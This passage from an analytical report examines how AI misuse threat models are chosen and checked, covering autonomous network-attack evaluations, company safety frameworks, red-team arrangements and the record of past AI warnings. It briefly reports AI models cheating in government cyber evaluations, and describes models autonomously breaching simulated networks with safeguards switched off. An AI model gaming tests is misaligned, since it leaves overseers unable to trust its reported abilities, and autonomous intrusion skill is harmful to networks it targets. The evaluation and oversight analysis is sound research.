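The cost fell quickly too. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the salary of $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind's team assumed for a security expert, $168 would buy about 42 minutes of work. A criminal would have other costs, including getting past the safeguards, which AISI had switched off. Even so, this is the sharp fall in the cost of attacks that the Google DeepMind team worried about in 2025.

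### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models also had no internet access, which may have made the task harder.

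AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are good evidence that the models can navigate a protected network on their own, but weaker evidence that the models can carry out an entire attack, because of the accidental head start. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

OpenAI's evidence about unknown flaws fills part of this gap. In expert-led assessments, Astra found such flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security-testing company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), found limits. On Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra at the easy level, and from 17 to 39 per cent at the hard level, but neither model solved any challenge at the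 top level, Elite.

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which can raise their scores. It has also found that models do better with more computing power, so a tight limit on computing power can lower their scores. Neither problem is likely to explain a change from no successes to 12 out of 12 on the same network.

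### What a 2025 threat model would have missed

A threat model limited to the capabilities of 2025 would still have been fairly alarming. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent that year to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. An analyst who knew of that case and the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 could have predicted that more attackers would use agents to exploit ordinary weaknesses on a large scale.

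Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported this a year later. On 24 November 2026, it announced a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. The attackers were using widely available software with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so they didn't need a model like Astra.

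The 2025 threat model would not have covered AI models that find unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. This omission matters because known and unknown flaws require different defences. An organisation can protect itself against a known flaw by promptly installing the update, but no update exists for a flaw that only the attacker has found. For those flaws, the organisation needs other protections, such as dividing its network so that one break-in does not expose everything.

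So far, this ability has had more visible effects on repairs than on attacks. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of the NCSC says that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This may be because defenders got access first, because safeguards worked, or because attackers are slow to change methods that still succeed. A 2025 threat model would therefore have covered much of the AI-assisted attack activity that the NCSC reported in 2026, but would have given OpenAI no reason to prepare for Astra.

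### The category missing from Anthropic's list

Anthropic's February 2026 list of priority threat models has no category for cyberattacks. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The omission does not show that Anthropic was unaware of the danger. Jackson and colleagues note that an earlier version of its scaling policy, 2.2, described the ability to automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks, but did not assign it a risk level. They also note that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks.

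By Anthropic's own criteria, the omission may still have been right despite the progress of 2026, because those criteria give great weight to potential damage and the attacks the NCSC describes are far from catastrophic. Smaller attacks may give warning of larger ones, but the warning may be short. Results improved from three successes in ten attempts on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a well-protected one in only seven months.

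The omission does show that Anthropic's scaling policy contains no public if-then commitment for cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI publicly promised what it would do when a model became Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy came after the Mythos results and did not add such a commitment. Adding a cyber threshold would have had little downside, even if Anthropic thought a catastrophe unlikely.

### How much warning is enough

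Developers must start building a safeguard early enough to finish it before it is needed. AISI's measurements allow a rough calculation of how much models could improve in that time. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend.

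Suppose that models become dangerous when they can complete 20-hour tasks, and that safeguards take six months to build. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, the developer has to start building when models reach about 12 hours; if it doubles every 4.7 months, at about eight hours. If the developer assumes the slower rate but the faster one is correct, models will reach 20 hours about three and a half months after work starts, and the safeguards will be about two and a half months late. The margin therefore has to allow for errors in the estimated trend as well as for building time.

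OpenAI defined its Critical threshold early, but it still had to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The delay was much better than discovering the danger after release, but the company would have lost less time if it had built more of those protections while the threshold was still hypothetical.

Defenders outside the AI companies need to look further ahead because they also have to prepare for models without safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, anyone could download a comparable model between roughly January and April 2027. These dates are only a planning assumption, because AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat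 the most recent jumps. But a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment has to start before it knows whether the dates are right.

### Why cyber does not settle the other cases

People cite cyber because its scenario came true, so Astra is weak evidence that forward-looking scenarios in general deserve more belief. Suppose analysts wrote down 20 speculative scenarios in April 2025, and models had gained the necessary abilities for four of them by the end of 2026. Someone who described only one of those four would make the analysts look much better than their success rate of 20 per cent. To judge forward-looking threat models fairly, researchers would need the full list, including the scenarios that did not come true.

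AI can also improve quickly at hacking because the work happens on computers, and software can often check within seconds whether an attack succeeded. Developers can therefore give a model thousands of attempts and train it on the results. A biology experiment, by contrast, can take days or weeks, uses physical materials, and may fail for reasons that nobody can identify from a written record.

A model can also carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas in the biological scenarios about novices, a person has to understand the model's advice and do the physical work. For mass persuasion, the model can write the messages, but the harm depends on how millions of people respond. Faster progress in hacking is weak evidence about either human step.

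Even for cyberattacks, the evidence so far confirms only the forecasts about what models would be able to do, not the forecasts of severe harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model's abilities. Severe harm also depends on access, intent and defence, which AISI's cyber ranges do not measure.

AISI's early estimate underestimated the speed of cyber progress, and the biosecurity specialists likewise expected AI's virology scores to rise more slowly than they did. This suggests that people who write threat models, for cyberattacks or other misuse, should expect test scores to rise sooner than specialists predict. They still need separate evidence, for each kind of misuse, that an attacker could use the tested skills to cause harm.

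## Who chooses the scenarios and what outsiders can check

The companies that build AI models mostly decide which kinds of misuse to gather evidence about. Their staff write the frontier safety frameworks, pick the tests and interpret the scores. The companies also hire specialists, as Anthropic did with its panel of biologists and chemists, but the specialists usually answer questions the company has already chosen. Companies compare their lists through the Frontier Model Forum. Agreement between the lists is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the members have similar products and commercial interests.

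Governments also choose scenarios, as the EU did when it specified four risks in its Code of Practice. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Because the center tests for national security risks, it has much more reason to study cyberattacks than romance fraud, however many victims the fraud has.

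Outside reviewers usually join the process last. Those who assessed Mythos 5.1 could object to how Anthropic had used its experts' opinions, but they worked from public evidence about tests Anthropic had already designed.

### Three ways to organise a red team

What a red team finds depends partly on who employs it. Goldstein and Sastry compare three arrangements:

| Who runs the red team | Strengths | Blind spots |
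| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own employees | They know the model and the latest ways of drawing out its abilities | They may know little about the field of misuse, think alike, lack time, or play down risks because their employer wants to release the model |
| Outside contractors | They bring wider expertise, depend less on the company's habits, and can raise the alarm about a premature release | Non-disclosure agreements may keep them quiet, and the company still decides whom to hire |
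| A third party that oversees the testing | It looks more objective, can set common rules for secrecy, and can vet a tester once for several companies | It needs enough money and staff, and it may depend on the company for its contract |

In the example of the gang that sends fake invoices, the company's employees would know how to get the best invoices out of the model, but perhaps not how criminals move the money afterwards. A former fraud investigator would know that. But if the company misdescribed the investigator's findings, a non-disclosure agreement might stop the investigator from publicly correcting it. Goldstein and Sastry want researchers to find out how often such agreements deter people from speaking. They also cite a proposal for a legal "safe harbor", which would protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

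Goldstein and Sastry's model for a third party is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars itself. They suggest that a government could require and run a few tests, while companies oversee a larger number of lower-risk ones. Testing for the gravest known dangers would then be more independent. But the required tests would not cover a new kind of misuse, so company employees would still have to discover it, and Goldstein and Sastry think those employees may have an incentive not to look.

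### Reasons to understate and reasons to dramatise

A developer that finds its model dangerous may have to delay it, so it has a reason not to find out. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this problem as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old thresholds triggered such demanding measures that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

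Changes to a company's thresholds are better evidence that it acted on an incentive than the incentive alone. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber test results that exceeded those thresholds, then published a final framework in August that omitted them.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording is defensible because almost any good research tool helps a research team, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is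 better or just more convenient. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

Some evidence, however, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI did not want only to clear their models for sale. Anthropic protected Opus 4 more strictly than its test results required, and OpenAI delayed Astra before it had confirmed the danger.

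Some critics make the opposite accusation, that developers dramatise danger to look powerful. In DRJ's *Decoding Anthropic’s Era of Fear Marketing*, Craig Jones, chief security officer at the security company Ontinue, argues that buyers who read that a model could be used to attack critical infrastructure conclude that it must be very useful. He adds that policymakers and journalists then repeat the warnings, which gives Anthropic influence over the rules for its industry. Jones thinks the company selects and frames real risks in ways that suit its business, but he does not accuse it of lying.

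Jones offers no evidence about what buyers think, and he infers the motive from the benefit. Some of his factual claims now look weak. He writes that Claude mainly helps people with relevant knowledge work a bit faster, but Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. He writes that state-backed groups are not waiting for Claude, but Anthropic's investigators found a Russian espionage group using it, though a sceptic could fairly reply that this evidence comes from Anthropic. His strongest complaint is that Anthropic tests its own models against its own rules and then reports the results.

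Companies may also hope to prevent regulation. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company could design its red-teaming to reassure regulators, and cite research suggesting that self-regulation can weaken public support for stricter rules.

The same company can benefit both when a whole category of danger sounds enormous and when the model it is about to sell falls just short of the threshold. Warnings therefore deserve more weight when the company has to give something up to make them. OpenAI lost time on Astra, whereas a company sacrifices almost nothing by putting a frightening paragraph in a launch document.

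### Twelve frameworks, graded

Anyone can check whether a company has explained its choices, though its motives are hard to prove. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by SaferAI's researchers, checks for such explanations by scoring companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It covers the twelve developers that kept a promise, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to publish a framework.

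| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |

Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and models how a risk could turn into harm. On modelling alone, Meta scored 41 per cent, xAI 31 per cent, and the other ten companies between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta gives a threat scenario for each catastrophe it wants to prevent. xAI sets out the main steps of a biological scenario, which SaferAI calls the only risk model in any of the frameworks. But xAI scored the lowest of the twelve on safeguards, at 5 per cent, so a company can describe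 a danger well and still say little about preventing it.

No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so readers can't tell whether a scenario was included because it is likely or because it would be severe. All twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk, and on using red-teaming results to update their risk models. If a red-teamer finds a danger that nobody had considered, the frameworks offer no clear way to add it to the list.

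Companies also gave little explanation for leaving risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on this measure. Cohere said it rejected nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considered the research on them immature. That reason makes those scenarios speculative, but it doesn't show that they are improbable.

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 47 per cent for risk identification, nearly three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

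The scores have limits, several of which SaferAI points out. The researchers graded documents, not behaviour, and a company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and based its criteria on a scheme that one of its own researchers had helped develop. Another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI gave them almost the same score. The gaps that all twelve companies share are more reliable than the ranking.

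### What secrecy hides

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model could help with a weapon might help somebody build one. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted some text because it would increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and would bring the public too little benefit. A reader who finds a redaction where the evidence should be cannot tell whether it covers an alarming test result, a trade secret or a guess, and so may be unable to tell a capability-grounded scenario from a speculative one.

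A June 2026 US executive order provided for a voluntary framework under which officials can examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order also classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials showed companies the final version in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public.

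Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models. This is also a choice of scenario, and a questionable one, because Britain's NCSC found attackers using cheap downloadable models that autumn. The public knows about the exclusion only because people at the meetings talked to reporters.

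Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use detailed hacking tests to evaluate or improve their own systems. But when the whole process is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the list of threats and the rules for choosing them. In a letter of 9 September published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework.

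### Eleven months without a filter

Sometimes the people who write a risk estimate do not know the relevant facts either. Anthropic's February 2026 estimate for known biological and chemical weapons relied partly on filters. In August, the company disclosed that these filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web reports that the gap covered all traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, around 133 million exchanges.

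A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so finding the dangerous conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

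Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those months for misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

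That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest for the red-teaming conversations, where an attacker was most likely to hide. If five of those 378 conversations had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time.

The February report did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Its threat model omitted hired contractors, and its estimate was based on an unchecked assumption that the filters covered everyone who mattered. Anthropic has now corrected the February rating from very low to low, and it shares the worry that similar gaps may exist. thezvi praises Anthropic for disclosing its failures, but notes that the company calls the published ones only a "representative sample".

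### Standards, reviewers and auditors

A common reporting standard for biological tests would give readers much of what they need without revealing anything dangerous. A developer could state which actor a test represents, what baseline it used, how many people took part, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed the developer's decision. Hong and colleagues published this kind of detail about their laboratory trial, so both sides can argue about what the results mean without guessing what happened. But such a standard would cover only tests that a company chose to run, and would not reveal a missing filter.

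Only reviewers with access to redacted evidence can check it. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR later used non-public material to review part of the February 2026 report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. That section covered automated research, not misuse, but the review shows that an outsider with access can disagree publicly.

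Such reviews remain largely at the company's discretion. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company judges that it has redacted the report significantly. They call the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review but did not for the August report. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do this work more broadly. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to use them.

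For the August report, Anthropic also used a Claude model with access to internal messages and code to review the section on misalignment. Anthropic published the resulting criticism, which was that the company had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. This extra check is useful, but it cannot replace an outside reviewer because the model is Anthropic's own product.

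The most ambitious plan comes from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the controls are also meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. That is a different problem from people misusing models, so the auditors may never examine how a company picks its misuse scenarios.

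What the auditors can catch will depend largely on whether they can inspect systems as well as documents. Even the unredacted version of Anthropic's February report would not have revealed the contractor gap, because the people who wrote it did not know about the gap. An auditor with access to the filter's records might have noticed that a platform with millions of conversations had never produced an alert.

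## How past warnings fared and what that did to their credibility

Most readers will never see an unredacted risk report or a filter's records, so they sensibly judge a new warning partly by how earlier ones turned out. But a warning can seem to fail for several reasons, and only some of them count against the people who gave it.

When the harm described in a warning has not happened, it can take years to tell why. The warning may be false, because the danger never existed or the facts in it were wrong. It may be early, because the danger is real but will come later than people expected. It may have led people to prevent the harm. Or it may be impossible to judge yet, because its deadline has not passed or it never had one.

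The year 2000 bug is the best-known example of people confusing a prevented harm with a false alarm. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that they would fail when 99 became 00. The date passed with little disruption, and many people decided that the fuss had been hysterical, although programmers had spent more than a decade repairing the software. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the harm, so the claim needs to be supported by a comparison, ideally with somebody who faced the same danger and did nothing.

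### The 2018 report and its five-year rule

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, companies and advocacy groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the first broad survey of AI misuse. It considered only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or was plausible within five years. This rule allowed some speculation but excluded anything that needed a distant breakthrough. The survey also left out indirect dangers such as mass unemployment.

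Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that attacks would become cheaper if AI did work that used to need skilled people. More attackers could then carry them out, each could attack more often, and victims who had not been worth the trouble would become worth it. Their leading example was phishing, where criminals had to choose between sending a few well-researched messages and sending millions of crude ones. They expected AI to weaken that trade-off, and added that attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

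The warning about AI-assisted fraud held up well. Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that they thought plausible within five years, by 2023. Fluent chatbots arrived at the end of 2022, and AI-assisted fraud is now well documented. Automated hacking took longer. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws, but models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems appeared only in 2026. That was three years after the five-year limit, but within "the coming decade" mentioned in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's press release about the report. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the five-year limit determined which technologies the researchers would consider and did not promise attacks by 2023.

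"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) also predicted that attacks would become harder to attribute, and the record on this is mixed. Anthropic found that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, but OpenAI exposed Russian campaigns through what the operatives had typed into ChatGPT. The paper's argument about anonymity did not account for the records that attackers leave with a company when they rent its model.

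The report's short stories are harder to score. In one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a finance minister. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and that some might not be technically possible within five years or might not happen even if they were. Because they gave no probabilities, the robot story can't be counted as a failed prediction, and the phishing example is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, since people who list enough scenarios will get some right.

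### GPT-2, which OpenAI held back

Brundage and colleagues had recommended that researchers explore assessing risks before publication. A year later, Brundage and two of those colleagues, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were among the seven signatories of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and said OpenAI would release only a much smaller version. It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing.

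OpenAI gave no date or probability for any of these. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that others could reproduce the work. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits.

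Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF, one of whose researchers had worked on the 2018 report, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published bullet points instead of the rigorous risk assessment it needed. The resulting coverage included a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

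OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. In a survey, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little risk. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know about every threat. That finding covered a period when the public had only the smaller versions, though critics often cite it as proof of a false alarm.

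The warning was early, as all four misuses have since become common with models far better than GPT-2. OpenAI had written in November that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. The case that the delay prevented any misuse is weaker. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several other researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. If a model of that quality were all that misuse required, those copies should have led to some.

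EFF's complaint about the evidence was therefore fair, even though the list of dangers was good. Later retellings have also exaggerated the episode. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the 2019 announcement.

### Election deepfakes

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to produce targeted propaganda and manipulated videos, and feared these might make truthful public debate harder to sustain. This fear was widespread before the elections of 2024. Nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January. The same month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

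Later counts found less deceptive AI content in elections than many people had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive half, it estimated that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related and political misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024.

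Both counts omit fakes that circulated in private messages or that nobody recognised, and neither measures whether a fake changed a vote. They are still good evidence against the prediction that AI fakes would swamp the 2024 elections. Safeguards may explain part of the low number, but not why people who did set out to deceive had so little need of AI.

The World Economic Forum's ranking has not been disproved, but it would be hard to disprove because it covered misinformation of every kind and gave no figure for AI's share. The US midterms of November 2026 tested the warnings again, with much better tools available for making video. Counting the fakes would not show whether the warnings were right, because better tools can increase the number of AI fakes without increasing the amount of deception. Researchers would again have to ask what each forger could have done without AI.

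### The 80 per cent of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management written with staff of the security company Safe Security. They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Because this claim was about the recent past, outsiders could check it at once.

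The figure depended on how Siegel and colleagues counted attacks. Eight groups account for all 2,272, so the paper apparently counted every attack by any group it classed as AI-enabled. By that rule, a single use of AI could make all of a group's attacks count. The result also depends heavily on how a few groups are classed. Without LockBit, the largest group with 815 attacks, the share falls to 52 per cent. Without RansomHub, the second largest, as well, it falls to 32 per cent.

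The evidence for the labels was poor. Gooding (2025) noted in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the paper cited US government advisories, none of which mentioned AI. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said the claim about them was false as well as unsupported. Siegel and colleagues had even given WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

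The claim also grew stronger as it spread. Siegel and colleagues' table linked the attacks to groups that used AI, but their title called the attacks "AI-Driven". By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) was telling security professionals that AI had powered the attacks and that criminals were deploying systems that could run whole campaigns by themselves.

MIT took the paper down at the end of October, more than six months after publication and within days of the public criticism. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Siegel replied that the main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but none of them depends on the 80 per cent figure. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported a year later does not support the figure either,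 because the figure described 2023 and 2024.

This is the clearest false warning of the set, and it shows how one bad claim can make people doubt a better one. Two weeks after MIT took the paper down, Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage case. Beaumont also criticized that report, and he had good reason to object to the missing technical details. But anyone who dismissed the case as another false warning would have been wrong, since Google later described similar attacks.

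### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and gave access to a group of business partners but not to the public. Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Thomas Friedman interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to write about the model in the New York Times. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram described one camp that saw a step towards the end of humanity and another that saw a marketing campaign, and compared the second camp's view to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) took the findings seriously and presented them as both good and bad news, since defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws.

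The best-argued doubts came from the AI critic Gary Marcus. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work on simplified versions of the tasks, that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors, and that it was not the immediate threat the public had been led to expect. He still took it as proof that regulation and technical defences needed improvement.

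AISI's tests partly support both sides. On average, Mythos completed only six more steps of the 32-step simulated attack than an earlier model, which looks incremental, but it was also the first model to finish. Marcus was right that no wave of new attacks followed immediately. In November 2026 the NCSC did report a marked rise in attacks, but the attackers were still relying on known weaknesses. Restricting access to Mythos may have prevented something worse, but nobody has a comparison that would show whether it did.

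The warning about Astra was easier to check, because OpenAI had defined a Critical cyber capability long beforehand and confirmed within weeks of the warning that the model had it. Governments had also issued warnings by then. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reported in June that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks within months. Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold ten weeks later, but it is a general model, so whether it fulfils the prediction depends on what "specialised" means.

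The warnings about what these models could do have therefore come true, but it is too early to judge the warnings about severe harm. Some of those may turn out to have helped prevent the harm they described, since software makers have been fixing hundreds of flaws.

Public discussion often mixes these claims with much larger ones. In mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warned of grave dangers from AI. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) found analysts sharply divided over whether AI might escape human control and kill millions. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said the media hyped existential risk out of proportion to its likelihood. Someone can agree with him and still accept the test results on Astra, because the two claims rest on different evidence.

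### Is it crying wolf?

Marcus makes the charge most directly in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He points out that some signers of the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now work at Anthropic, and accuses them of repeating the same "Scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

He is right about the people and the order of events, but any developer that holds a model back, studies it and then releases it will follow the same steps, whether its motive is caution or marketing. The evidence offered at the time is a better guide, because people who can check it don't have to rely on the developer's reputation. In 2019 OpenAI listed things that might go wrong. In 2026 Anthropic reported thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers, which others could confirm and repair, and a government institute tested the model. The Decoder compares the two episodes and concludes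 that this time there is real evidence.

Defenders of the warnings also reply that critics seldom cite a dated prediction of catastrophe that failed. Critics more often cite a call for precautions, and recommending a seat belt is not predicting a crash. The defenders are correct, but people who never commit to a date can't earn credit for being right. Precautions that prove needless also erode some trust. Some campaigners proposed strict controls on models no larger than ones already in public use, and when those models caused no catastrophe, the campaigners looked foolish regardless of what they had actually predicted.

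Simply counting false alarms can also mislead. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gave ten independent warnings of dangers at 5 per cent each, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none came true (0.95¹⁰). All ten would still have been good advice if the safeguards were worth building against a 5 per cent danger. To show bad judgement, a critic would have to find that dangers the adviser rated at 5 per cent happen much less often than one time in 20, which takes far more warnings than anyone has collected about AI.

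### What studies of the public have found

The best evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that people who hear many false warnings are less likely to take shelter. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the places could explain part of the difference in deaths.

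*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When participants were also told the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

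These results only partly apply to AI. A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year from one weather service, while warnings about AI misuse come from dozens of rival sources and many have no clear outcome. Still, the experiment gives anyone who warns about AI a practical reason to state a probability, even a low one.

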